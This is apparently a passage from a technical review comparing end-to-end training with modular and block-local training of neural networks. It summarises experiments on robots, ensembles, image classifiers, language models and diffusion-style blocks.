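where $X$ is the input and $\hat{Y}$ the network's output. The steps are equalities only if every layer keeps everything in its input that bears on $Y$.

Suppose a car has to choose among four equally likely commands: hard left, gentle left, hard right and gentle right. The direction depends on the car's position and the force depends on whether the road is icy, so specifying the correct command takes two bits. If the perception network outputs only the position, the controller receives only one of those bits, and no controller can choose correctly more than half the time.

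The inequality alone doesn't favour joint training, because it holds for every chain of layers, including one trained end to end. Tishby and Zaslavsky want each layer to discard as much as possible about its input while keeping as much as possible about the output, since a needlessly detailed representation generalizes badly from a finite sample. The service view therefore rests on the third premise, that the final loss is a better guide to what to discard than a loss written for the interface. This premise gives little reason to train jointly when the interface is wide enough to pass on nearly everything, or when the designer knows exactly what information the decision requires.

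A small calculation shows how a sensible-looking loss can go wrong. Two routes actually take 10 and 11 minutes. A model predicts both times, and a planner takes the route with the lower prediction.

| Predicted times | Squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | 4 + 4 = 8 | First | 0 |
| 10.6 and 10.4 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | Second | 1 |

The second pair of predictions is eleven times better by squared error, but it sends the driver the wrong way. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) defines a loss that corresponds to the last column: the true cost of the decision that a prediction leads to, minus the cost of the best decision. This loss is difficult to train on directly because the planner's choice changes only when the predictions cross, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother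 substitute and prove that it has the same best solution under certain conditions on the data.

Perfect predictions always give the right route, so the two losses conflict only where some error is unavoidable. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiments, training for the decision generally helped more as the form of the prediction model suited the data less. *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2020) gives an example with two routes and one input feature, where the best route switches at a feature value of 0.28. A decision tree trained on squared error split the data in the wrong place and predicted that the same route was always faster, which is wrong for 28% of feature values. Its decision error came close to zero with four levels of splits, whereas a tree trained on the decision loss needed only one level. So a more flexible prediction model can make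 up for a badly matched loss, at least on a problem this simple.

### Joint training on a robot and on graphs

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), Levine, Finn and colleagues tested the service view on a physical robot. They trained a seven-layer network with 92,000 weights to turn camera images and joint readings into motor torques for a robot arm. The arm had to hang a coat hanger on a rack, push a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle.

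The team compared three versions of the network, and in all of them the vision layers first learned to predict where objects were. In one version, those layers then stayed fixed and passed the predicted position to the control layers. Another also kept them fixed but passed on their *feature points*, a set of image coordinates that mark where the network's visual features appear. In the end-to-end version, the vision layers passed on feature points too, and went on learning together with the control layers. These are the success rates for object positions that the robot had trained on:

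| Task (number of trials) | Predicted position | Feature points | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger (18) | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Shape cube (27) | 0% | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Toy hammer (45) | 8.9% | 62.2% | 91.1% |
| Bottle cap (27) | – | 55.6% | 88.9% |

The predicted position was accurate to about a centimetre, but many tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres. The data processing inequality describes this kind of loss at an interface. Joint training mattered even more on the shape cube with visual distractors, where the end-to-end version succeeded 87.5% of the time and the feature-point version 40%.

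Because the feature-point and end-to-end versions have the same architecture, the table separates the effect of joint training from that of a wider interface between vision and control. On the shape cube, replacing the predicted position with feature points raised success from 0% to 70% without joint training. Joint training added another 26 percentage points. On the three tasks with complete results, the wider interface accounts for 65% to 75% of the total improvement, so much of the apparent benefit of joint training comes from no longer reducing the scene to a few coordinates.

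The remaining improvement fits the service view well. After joint training, more of the feature points lay on the target objects and fewer on the background. But joint training also let the vision layers learn from images of the task itself, beyond the roughly 1,000 images used to pretrain them, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement. The network also had more direct guidance than a single distant goal would give, because it learned to reproduce, from images, successful movements worked out by a separate algorithm that had access to the true object positions.

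*End to end learning and optimization on graphs* (Wilder, Ewing and colleagues, 2019) puts an optimizer inside the training loop. In one of its tasks, the program is given only 40% of the links in a graph, such as a network of papers that cite one another, and has to divide the nodes into five communities. The score, modularity, measures how far the number of links inside communities, including hidden links, exceeds the number expected by chance. The usual two-stage approach trains a model to predict the missing links, then runs a standard community-finding algorithm on the completed graph.

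Wilder and colleagues' system, ClusterNet, doesn't predict links at all. A network assigns each node $j$ a position $x_j$, and a clustering layer groups nodes whose positions are close. Ordinary clustering puts each node in exactly one group, which would block the gradient in the same way as the choice of route. ClusterNet uses fractional membership instead:

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,\lVert x_j - \mu_k\rVert)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(-\beta\,\lVert x_j - \mu_\ell\rVert)}.$$

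Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of group $k$, and a larger $\beta$ makes membership closer to all-or-nothing. Since $r_{jk}$ changes smoothly with the positions, training can pass the error in the final grouping back through the clustering layer to adjust the positions.

On two citation networks, ClusterNet scored 0.54 and 0.55, while the best two-stage methods scored 0.17 and 0.21. On the second network, a standard algorithm run on only the visible links scored 0.42, so predicting the missing links gave a much worse result than learning nothing. The link predictor was still better than chance at predicting links, ranking a real link above a false one about 76% of the time, averaged over all the data sets.

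These results support training for the decision, but not joint training on its own. Wilder and colleagues also trained a plain neural network end to end on the same objective, without the clustering layer, and it scored only 0.16 and 0.02 on the same two networks. Joint training worked well only when the designers had built a suitable procedure into the architecture, an approach they call a "middle path". Even with such a procedure, ClusterNet lost to a two-stage method on one of two data sets in a test on unseen graphs, where the program had to place facilities so that no node was too far from one. The average worst distance was 6.88 for the two-stage method and 7.88 for ClusterNet.

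### The entanglement view

In the route example, predictions of 12 and 13 minutes lead to the right choice, and so would predictions of 112 and 113. A loss on the choice alone doesn't keep the numbers close to real travel times. A second program that used them to announce the driver's arrival time could be wrong by more than an hour and a half. On the service view, the benefit comes from this freedom, but on the entanglement view the freedom is a defect because neither people nor other programs can rely on what the numbers mean.

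The case for this view starts from ordinary engineering, where people manage complex systems by giving each part a job that they can describe, test and change separately. A single objective rewards only the combined result, so the parts can divide the work in any way that produces that result, and each part adapts to whatever the others are doing. A problem in one part will therefore interfere with the training of the rest, and a later change to one part will disrupt the others.

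Sculley and colleagues at Google describe how coupling affects later changes to a model, with the principle that changing anything changes everything. In a model with input features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, retraining after the distribution of $x_1$ changes may also change the weights on all the other features. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings or the way engineers sample the data.

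Suppose a car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead by combining a camera reading and a radar reading. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of its error. If the two are equally accurate, each gets a weight of 0.5. If an engineer then halves the camera's typical error, retraining shifts the weights to 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar, even though the radar itself hasn't changed.

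Improving a part can also make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues give the example of an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several models. Suppose it averages the predictions of two models, each with a typical error of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the mean squared error of the average is $(4+4)/4 = 2$. If an engineer then reduces the first model's typical error to 1.8, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.5 with the second model's, the mean squared error of the average rises to $(3.24 + 4 + 3.6)/4 = 2.71$.

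Sculley and colleagues also warn against the *correction cascade*. A team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first model's output. Another team then trains a third model to correct the second model's output. Eventually, improving any one model makes the whole system less accurate.

These are good arguments that learned systems are hard to take apart, but not against end-to-end training. The camera and the radar could come from different factories. The models in an ensemble often learn separately, and a correction cascade is a staged pipeline. One remedy Sculley and colleagues suggest for a cascade is to have the original model learn the corrections itself. So training the parts one at a time isn't enough to prevent entanglement.

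Glasmachers criticizes joint training itself. Designers break a hard problem into parts and give the network a module for each, but end-to-end training ignores this decomposition and relies on gradient descent to get from random weights to a working whole. He expects this to fail as systems grow, because the modules get no useful error signal as long as none of them works. He also suggests that the data needed could grow exponentially with the number of modules.

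To test this, he built a module with 94 weights that takes a number from 1 to 10, passes it through a bottleneck of four sigmoid units and has to reproduce it as output. One module learns this easily. When he stacked several and trained them together, each extra module multiplied the training time by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

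He then put the same modules on top of a small network that recognized handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. With one module, accuracy fell to nearly 99%. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognize all ten digits, and with three, only one did. With four, no part of the network learned, and even the first layer's filters stayed close to their random starting values. Starting from well-trained filters didn't help, although training left those filters intact.

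The design of the module may have contributed as much to this failure as joint training did. The slope of a sigmoid unit is never more than 0.25. The module's output layer converts ten scores into probabilities, and when these are all near 0.1, its slope is only about 0.09. Both slopes enter the downstream Jacobian, so each extra module shrinks the error signal considerably unless large weights compensate. By 2017, researchers were training much deeper image classifiers end to end, using other kinds of units and shortcuts around layers. The experiment shows that joint training can break down in a small system where every part is easy to train alone, but it doesn't establish that the number of modules is the cause.

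Another of Glasmachers' experiments doesn't have this weakness. A simulated robot must choose five moves in advance, and 25 of the 1,024 possible sequences reach the goal. One module, the world model, learns to predict the results of moves, and another learns to choose moves using those predictions. When the two learned together, the robot found a solution in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, it settled on turning on the spot, which avoids penalties. When trained separately, both modules learned without trouble, the world model from random moves and the move-chooser from an already trained world model.

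Here the modules held each other back mainly through data. They did not share a loss, since the world model learned from the moves the robot actually made and the rewards it received, while the move-chooser learned from predicted rewards. But poor choices kept the world model from getting data on the useful parts of the map. This supports training in stages when one part collects the other's data, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a single loss trains both.

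Glasmachers calls his examples "somewhat contrived" and says he has no general replacement for end-to-end learning. He also lists as a merit of joint training that every learning step is directed at the final goal, which summarizes the service view.

### The design view

The design view treats joint and separate training as two ends of a range, whereas the other two views treat them as alternatives. The strength of the coupling depends on the objective, the architecture and the size of the parts, all of which designers choose. The best strength differs between systems, so neither extreme should be best for all of them.

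Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, tested this with a loss that blends the two extremes. They trained ensembles of $M$ networks to classify images. Each member $j$ gives a set of class probabilities $q_j$, and averaging the members' raw scores before converting them to probabilities gives the ensemble's prediction, $\bar{q}$. With $p$ for the correct answer and $D$ for the distance between two sets of probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the loss is

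$$L_\lambda = \lambda\, D(p \,\Vert\, \bar{q}) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} D(p \,\Vert\, q_j).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ each network learns independently from its own error. At $\lambda = 1$ only the combined prediction counts, and the ensemble is one large network trained end to end. The gradient shows what happens in between. When each member outputs a single number $\hat{y}_j$, the average output is $\bar{y}$ and the target is $y$, member $j$ receives the signal

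$$\frac{1}{M}\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_j + \lambda\,\bar{y} - y\right].$$

The other members enter only through $\lambda\bar{y}$, so $\lambda$ sets the strength of the training coupling. Suppose the target is 1 and two members output 1.7 and 0.3. Independent training would correct each member's error of 0.7, but end-to-end training gives neither any signal because their average is exactly right. They can stay wrong for as long as their errors cancel. At $\lambda = 0.99$, each gets a signal one hundredth as strong as in independent training, which still pushes it slowly toward the right answer.

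The best value of $\lambda$ depended on how capable the individual networks were. In one test on small pictures of clothing, a single network with 1,024 hidden units had an error rate of 10.2%. Webb and colleagues spread the same number of weights over 256 networks of four hidden units each. When these networks were trained independently, the ensemble's error rate was 16.3%. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it fell to 10.3%, slightly better than with full end-to-end training.

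For large networks, the result was the opposite. With ensembles of DenseNets, a much stronger type of image classifier, the error rates on a harder set of photographs with 100 classes were:

| Ensemble | $\lambda = 0$ (independent) | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 1$ (end to end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 smaller networks | 25.0% | 23.5% | 25.9% | 29.6% |
| 8 medium networks | 19.9% | 20.0% | 22.4% | 25.7% |
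| 4 larger networks | 17.8% | 18.8% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

End-to-end training was the worst of the four settings in every row. Independent training was best for the larger networks and, narrowly, for the medium ones, while a half-and-half blend was best for the smaller networks. Another test used ensembles of 16 convolutional networks, with members ranging from 70,000 to 1.2 million weights. The best $\lambda$ fell steadily as the members grew, and at 1.2 million weights it lay clearly between the extremes.

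Webb and colleagues attribute the failure of end-to-end training to what they call *model dominance*. One strong network fits the training data early, the shared error shrinks, and the others receive too little signal to learn much. In their experiments, whichever network was ahead after three passes through the data came to dominate the ensemble. Dominance didn't occur with the tiny networks, none of which could do the task alone.

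The most useful result for the design view comes from Webb and colleagues, who removed random networks from the ensemble of 256 at test time. The ensemble trained end to end lost accuracy quickly because its members depended on one another to correct their mistakes, which is a form of fit coupling. The independently trained ensemble lost little accuracy, but it was less accurate to begin with. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the full ensemble was as accurate as the end-to-end one, and it kept that accuracy with more than half of its members removed. In this case, giving a tiny weight to each member's individual loss removed most of the fit coupling without reducing accuracy.

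This result has limits. The networks in an ensemble run in parallel and are combined only at the output, whereas the layers of an ordinary network feed into each other, so removing half the ensemble has no obvious equivalent there. Smaller values of $\lambda$ also change the objective, so they show that designers can weaken the coupling, not that end-to-end training itself can produce separable parts. And some of the trouble at $\lambda = 1$ may come from the optimizer. Webb and colleagues calculate that, for single-number outputs, the loss near a solution is $1/(1-\lambda)$ times steeper in some directions than in others, a factor that is 100 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Simple gradient descent handles such a disparity poorly, and they leave open whether more sophisticated methods would do better.

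### Five questions on which the views part

None of these experiments establishes which view is right, partly because each side chose a system that suited its case. But the views also make different predictions about five questions that researchers have tested more widely.

| Question | Service view | Entanglement view | Design view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can parts learn without gradients passing between them? | Only with a loss of accuracy, which grows on harder tasks | Yes, and large systems will learn more reliably that way | Yes, at a cost that depends on the local losses and the size of the parts |
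| Do trained parts fit only each other? | Mostly, because each has adapted to its neighbours | Yes, and substitutes will fail badly | Some do, depending on architecture, size and data |
| Does the representation show what the output depends on? | Mostly, because training keeps what the decision needs | No, because one loss doesn't care how the work is divided | Only if the objective or architecture encourages it |
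| Can engineers change one part while the rest stays the same? | Only if the other parts can then readjust | Rarely, and side effects will appear in unexpected places | Yes, where the architecture confines the effects |
| What does built-in separation cost? | Accuracy, especially with a narrow interface | Little, and easier maintenance repays it | Anything from nothing to a great deal, depending on the interface |

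The theory of *backward feature correction* gives the strongest form of the service view's answer on gradients. It holds that training the higher layers also repairs faulty features in the lower ones. If so, a layer that finishes training alone will still have errors that only signals from higher layers can remove. On what representations show, the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* goes furthest in the other direction, holding that a network can produce the right outputs from a disorderly internal structure. The drawbacks of separating representations from decisions depend on designs such as concept bottlenecks and modular training, which force a division that a single loss would not.

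The service and entanglement views predict mostly the same results for substitutes and isolated changes, but differ on whether the accuracy gained from coupling justifies the difficulties it causes. Experiments on substitutes and isolated changes can therefore distinguish either view from the design view, but not from each other. Training without shared gradients and measuring the accuracy lost by separating representations from decisions are better tests, because the service view predicts a loss of accuracy in both cases, while the entanglement view predicts little or none.

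## Can the parts be trained without gradients passing between them?

The parts can be trained without gradients passing between them, but in most direct comparisons the resulting network is less accurate than one trained end to end. The gap depends on the number and size of the parts and on the loss used to train each one. It is one measure of what a network gains from the gradients that normally pass from later layers to earlier ones during training.

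### Local learning as an algorithm

Local learning takes an ordinary network and splits its layers into $K$ consecutive blocks, $F_1$ to $F_K$, with a stop-gradient, written sg, at each boundary:

$$h_1 = F_1(x), \qquad h_k = F_k(\mathrm{sg}[h_{k-1}]) \quad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, K.$$

Every block except the last also gets an *auxiliary head*, a small extra network that predicts the final answer from that block's output. Each training step then goes as follows:

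1. The input passes through all the blocks in order, exactly as in the original network.
2. Each head makes its prediction, and comparing this with the correct answer gives the block's own loss, $L_k$. The last block uses the network's real readout.
3. The gradient of $L_k$ updates block $k$ and its head, and nothing else.

After training, engineers throw the heads away and keep the original network. With $K = 1$ there are no boundaries, so the algorithm is ordinary end-to-end training.

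In the NVIDIA car's network, one could block gradients between the convolutional layers and the fully connected layers, and give the convolutional layers a small head that outputs its own steering command. The convolutional layers would then learn features that help this head steer, which may not be the ones the fully connected layers could use best.

The main appeal of training blocks locally is that it uses less memory. End-to-end training has to store every layer's activations until the error signal comes back, while a locally trained block needs to store only its own. Blocks on separate machines can also update without waiting for one another's error signals.

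A stop-gradient between two blocks removes the training coupling in only one direction. Block 1 gets no signal from block 2, but block 2 still has to learn from whatever block 1 currently produces. Each block's gradient takes its output error and downstream Jacobian from the block's own head, but it still depends on the upstream activation.

### Backward feature correction

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, give a theoretical reason to expect trouble. In their example, a network has to learn a target built out of a simpler polynomial, $p = x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$:

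$$p + \tfrac{1}{10}\,(p + x_3^2)^2.$$

The units in their networks square their inputs, so each layer doubles the degree of the polynomials the network can represent. Suppose the lower layer can produce polynomials of degree 4 and the upper layer polynomials of degree 8. It is then best for the lower layer to learn $p$ and the upper layer to build the squared term from it.

If the lower layer trains alone, it looks for the degree-4 polynomial that best fits the whole target, including the squared term that it cannot represent. Allen-Zhu and Li give an example of what it might find:

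$$(x_1^2 + \sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2 + 2x_2^4.$$

This mixes $x_3$ into a feature that should contain only $x_1$. The mixture improves the fit because the squared term expands to include $0.1x_3^4$, which the lower layer can match exactly, and $0.2x_1^4x_3^2$, which it can only approximate. But an upper layer trained on this feature builds on its error, which then spreads to every later layer.

When both layers train together, the upper layer starts to learn the squared term, even from imperfect features, and that term disappears from the error that the two layers share. Approximating the term in the lower layer then reduces the error less, so the lower layer's feature moves back toward $x_1^4$, which helps the upper layer. This process is called *backward feature correction*. A stop-gradient prevents it because the lower layer's own loss always contains the whole target.

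Allen-Zhu and Li prove that joint training succeeds in this way for a narrow class of functions. The network must use squaring units, have some connections that skip layers, and output a sum of contributions from its layers. The target must come from a network of the same kind whose layers narrow quickly, with each layer contributing much less than the one before. The depth must also grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and $\log\log d$ is below 5 even for a million inputs. Under these conditions, a variant of gradient descent reaches any error $\varepsilon$ using time and data polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$.

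They also prove that some other methods, including kernel methods and two-layer networks, need vastly more time or data. They don't prove this for layer-by-layer training, but say they don't believe it can learn these functions in polynomial time. Later accounts sometimes miss this difference. For example, *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) describes the paper as proving that layer-wise training cannot match end-to-end learning on restricted function classes.

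The effect seems to occur in practical networks. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for 80 passes through the data, by which time it had stopped improving. They then trained all the layers together, and pictures of the first layer's filters show that they improved again.

### Information that later blocks need

A second explanation starts from the data processing inequality, which says that later layers cannot recover information that an early layer has discarded. A local block has a reason to keep only what its own small head can use. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, tested this on ResNet-32, an image classifier, with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They gave every block a linear classifier as its head and the usual classification loss:

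| Blocks | 1 (end to end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

They then fitted linear probes to each layer. In the locally trained networks, a probe on the first block or two classified images much better than a probe at the same depth in the end-to-end network. But the later blocks improved accuracy very little, and the end-to-end network eventually overtook the locally trained ones.

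A linear probe detects only information that is easy to read out, so the team also trained a new convolutional network on each layer's frozen features. These new networks were equally accurate at every depth of the end-to-end network, but in the locally trained networks their accuracy fell within the first few blocks. The early blocks had made the label easier to read out while discarding details that a deeper network could have used. This method can underestimate the information in a layer, since a better network might recover more, but the original network's later layers would also have difficulty extracting that information.

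Wang and colleagues' remedy, InfoPro, adds a decoder to each block that tries to reconstruct the input image from the block's output. In effect, each block minimizes

$$-\lambda_1 I(h;x) - \lambda_2 I(h;y),$$

where $h$ is the block's output, $x$ the image and $y$ the label. The first term rewards keeping information about the image, and the second rewards keeping information about the label. Accuracy dropped significantly when $\lambda_1$ was close to zero. With both terms, Wang and colleagues report accuracy competitive with end-to-end training on five data sets, using less than 40% of the memory. If that holds generally, the losses in the table come from a short-sighted local objective and not from the missing gradients as such.

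In *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Lyu, Wu and Du (2025) do nearly the opposite. They penalize each layer for the entropy of its output, which pushes it to discard information, and they too report results on a par with end-to-end training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR images. The two claims are compatible only if what matters is which information a block discards, not how much.

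Lyu and colleagues also found that in end-to-end training the lower layers settle before the upper layers, and they conclude that backpropagation implicitly trains a network layer by layer. But the lower layers were receiving error signals from above the whole time, so this doesn't show that they would have learned the same features without those signals.

### Image classifiers as of 2024

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, took local learning close to its limit, with a single layer or the smallest possible group of layers in each block. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the standard classification loss and the best auxiliary head they tried:

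| Network | End to end | Layer-wise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 2.2 |
| ResNet18 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 4.0 |
| ResNet50 | 94.7% | 90.4% | 4.3 |

Moving from the shallowest network to the deepest added 3.2 percentage points to end-to-end accuracy but only 1.1 to layer-wise accuracy. A different loss, which pulls images of the same class together, raised ResNet50's accuracy to 92.0% with layer-wise training and 96.3% with end-to-end training, so the difference stayed at 4.3 points.

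In their most informative experiment, they tested which layers were responsible for the lower accuracy. They took a ResNet50 trained layer by layer to 89.9% accuracy, found the depth at which its linear probes stopped improving, and retrained everything after that point end to end. If the early layers had produced good features that the later layers used badly, retraining should have brought accuracy close to the 94.8% of the end-to-end network. Accuracy rose only to 90.8%, less than a fifth of the difference.

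So most of the damage was in the early layers. This fits the loss of information that Wang and colleagues describe, but it fits backward feature correction just as well, since the frozen early layers could not be corrected. Retraining the early layers too, from the same weights, would show whether joint training can still repair them.

Sakamoto and Sato also measured how strongly each layer's activations depended on the input image and on the label, using a statistical measure called HSIC. Under end-to-end training, the layers behaved differently from one another. In the deeper networks, the middle layers compressed the input while the last layer kept a strong dependence on the label. Under layer-wise training, all the layers behaved alike. They compressed the input, or retained more of it when the loss rewarded keeping information, as Wang and colleagues' does. This makes sense because layer-wise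 training gives every layer the same objective, while a single final loss lets a middle layer compute something useful only to later layers.

### Language models with 125 and 400 million weights

These results come from small image classifiers, and language models could behave differently. In October 2026, Moon and colleagues published the most careful comparison so far for language models trained from scratch. They trained transformers of two sizes, one with about 125 million weights in 12 layers and the other with about 400 million in 24. They divided the layers of each size into one, two or four blocks of equal depth. The smaller model trained on 2.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text, and the larger on 7.5 billion.

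The measure is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token in text it has not seen, in units called nats. Lower is better. End-to-end training reached 2.771 nats for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger one. The table shows how much worse the local versions did with three designs of auxiliary head:

| Auxiliary head | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
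|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feedforward network | +0.046 | +0.132 | +0.041 | +0.112 |
| With an added transformer layer | +0.028 | +0.078 | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| Same, first block predicting two tokens | +0.017 | +0.074 | +0.027 | +0.062 |

A gap of 0.062 nats means that the model assigns the correct token about 6% less probability on average than its end-to-end counterpart does. At 0.027 nats, it assigns under 3% less. Going from two blocks to four triples the number of boundaries, from one to three, and in five of the six comparisons it multiplied the gap by 2.3 to 2.9. Each extra boundary therefore widened the gap by roughly as much as the first.

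Moon and colleagues also tracked each block's own loss during training. With four blocks and heads that predicted only the next token, the four loss curves nearly coincided, so the first block alone did almost as well as the whole stack. They call this *representation myopia*, meaning that each block acts as a complete next-token predictor and does little to prepare features for the blocks after it. A stronger head lowered all four curves without separating them. Sakamoto and Sato's layer-wise classifiers levelled off with depth in the same way. As Moon and colleagues point out, the similar losses don't directly show that the early blocks discarded any particular information.

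Moon and colleagues also trained some heads to predict the token after next, so that blocks would keep information that may help with that token even if it doesn't help with the next one. With four blocks, doing this for the first block reduced the gap from 0.075 to 0.062 nats in the larger model and from 0.078 to 0.074 in the smaller one. When every auxiliary head had to predict both tokens, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.082, larger than with next-token prediction alone. The team hypothesizes that information about the more distant future helps while many layers remain to use it, but competes with the immediate prediction near the end of the network.

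In another attempt, the local objective led blocks to learn shortcuts. The team trained them to pick out their own future activations from among decoys, a task meant to reward features that predict what comes next. With decoys from the same text, the blocks solved the task by encoding each token's position, and the final loss was above 7 nats. With decoys from other texts, they combined position with information that roughly identified the document. Even alongside ordinary next-token prediction, this version had a gap of 0.154 nats with a single boundary, larger than the plain feedforward head's gap with three.

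Every configuration ran with only one random seed, and the noise estimate, about 0.0025 nats, comes from a single pair of identical runs. By that estimate, two-token prediction improved the larger model, but the smaller model's apparent improvement might be noise.

The models were also trained on the same number of tokens, but not with the same amount of computation. The auxiliary heads take a lot of computation because each one scores the entire vocabulary. With four blocks and the best design, they added 97% to the training computation of the smaller model and 48% to that of the larger one. An end-to-end model given that much more computation would presumably have improved, so the table understates the disadvantage of local learning when computation is limited. Local learning may still be worthwhile when memory is limited, since using four blocks cut the larger model's peak memory per machine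 by about half.

I think these results are only weak evidence that the problem fades with scale. With four blocks, all three gaps were smaller at 400 million weights than at 125 million, but one fell only from 0.078 to 0.075, which is barely more than the noise. With two blocks, two of the three gaps grew. The larger model also has twice as many layers, so its four blocks have six layers each instead of three, and deeper blocks could explain the smaller gaps without any effect of scale.

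Moon and colleagues summarize earlier experiments by Laskin and colleagues, who tested a compromise in which neighbouring blocks share a layer and average its two updates. In a tiny four-layer transformer, the best losses were 3.62 nats for end-to-end training, 3.66 for overlapping blocks and 3.73 for two separate blocks. Sharing a layer therefore closed more than half of the gap between separate blocks and end-to-end training. In a somewhat larger transformer, overlapping blocks did no better than three separate blocks, so the benefit is not reliable.

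### A denoising task for every block

*DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) claims to match end-to-end training by giving the blocks different jobs. The idea comes from *diffusion models*, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A diffusion model can learn to remove heavy noise independently of how it will later remove light noise, so the steps are natural units to train separately.

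To convert a network, the method divides its layers into blocks and assigns each block a range of noise levels $\sigma$. In training, block $b$ receives the ordinary input $x$ together with a noisy version of the correct answer $y$, and learns to recover the answer:

$$L_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(\sigma)\,\text{Loss}\big(F_b(x,\; y + \sigma\epsilon,\; \sigma),\; y\big)\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $w(\sigma)$ a weight for each noise level. For a classifier, $y$ is a vector that stands for the label. When the finished network runs, there is no answer to start from, so the first block receives pure noise and each later block refines the estimate it gets from the one before.

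This removes both halves of the training coupling, because no block needs another block's gradients or activations. The noisy answer replaces the activations. In principle, this also avoids the collapse that Moon and colleagues saw, since the blocks no longer have identical tasks.

Training in blocks came close to end-to-end training on classification and did as well or better on image generation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a vision transformer trained in three blocks reached 59.30% accuracy, compared with 60.25% end to end. Image generation on ImageNet was scored with a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Measured against the training images, the distance was 9.00 with three blocks and 9.01 end to end. Measured against the test images, it was 10.63 with three blocks and 12.09 end to end. Using more blocks gave worse results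 in a slightly different version of the method, where the distance to the test images was 9.90 with two blocks and 14.43 with six.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, applied the same method to text, one byte at a time. Their company, Spheroid Labs, wants to train models across many small computers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. They report a loss of 1.359 nats per byte with three blocks of four layers each, compared with about 1.32 for a transformer trained end to end.

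They also found that the denoising task can fail when the noise is very light. The noisy answer then reveals the real one, so a block can do well in training by copying it and ignoring the context. The finished network starts from pure noise, so it has nothing to copy. With noise levels from 0.1 to 2, the blocks' own losses looked excellent, but the network's loss was 14.3 nats, compared with 5.5 for guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes. With noise levels from 1 to 10, the network's loss fell to 2.76 in the same short test.

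Block size mattered here too. Toth and Oprisa kept the total depth at 12 layers and varied how they divided it. In short runs, the loss fell from 2.73 with 12 blocks of one layer to 2.64 with six blocks of two, 2.56 with four blocks of three and 2.20 with three blocks of four.

### Which comparisons are like for like

| Comparison | End to end | Separate blocks | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakamoto and Sato, CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 94.7% | 90.4% | Smallest possible blocks |
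| Moon and colleagues, 400M, four blocks | 2.418 nats per token | 2.480 | Blocks used 48% more computation |
| Shing and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 60.25% | 59.30% | Weak baseline |
| Shing and colleagues, ImageNet generation | 12.09 | 10.63 | Task already splits by noise level |
| Shing and colleagues, news text | 0.50 | 0.71 | Different ways of sampling |
| Toth and Oprisa, bytes of text | about 1.32 nats per byte | 1.359 | Approximate reference |

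The comparisons by Sakamoto and Sato and by Moon and colleagues are the cleanest because the two networks in each have the same architecture and the same final test, but differ in whether gradients cross the boundaries. Both comparisons show a gap between the two networks' test results.

Shing and colleagues' image generation results are also a fair comparison of two systems. But an ordinary diffusion model already learns each noise level from its own separate error, so splitting it into blocks loses much less than splitting a classifier would. Each denoising step also uses only one block, so the blocks are closer to separate specialized models than to successive layers of one network. The same applies to their text model, which learns to fill in masked characters. Training it as three blocks gave 1.45 bits per character, better than the 1.56 from end-to-end training. These results show that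 joint training is unnecessary when the task already divides into parts that can be learned separately.

The weakest comparison is the one that matters most for language models, in which Shing and colleagues converted an ordinary next-token model. The converted model has no straightforward way to compute the probability of a given text, so they scored generated text on its similarity to human writing and on the probability that two other language models assigned to it. The end-to-end model drew its words at random from the likelier candidates, while the converted model always took its top choice. Other language models tend to assign higher probability to text made of top choices, so some of the apparent parity could come from this difference in sampling. On a second collection of web text, the end-to-end model scored slightly better on similarity, at 0.85 against 0.82.

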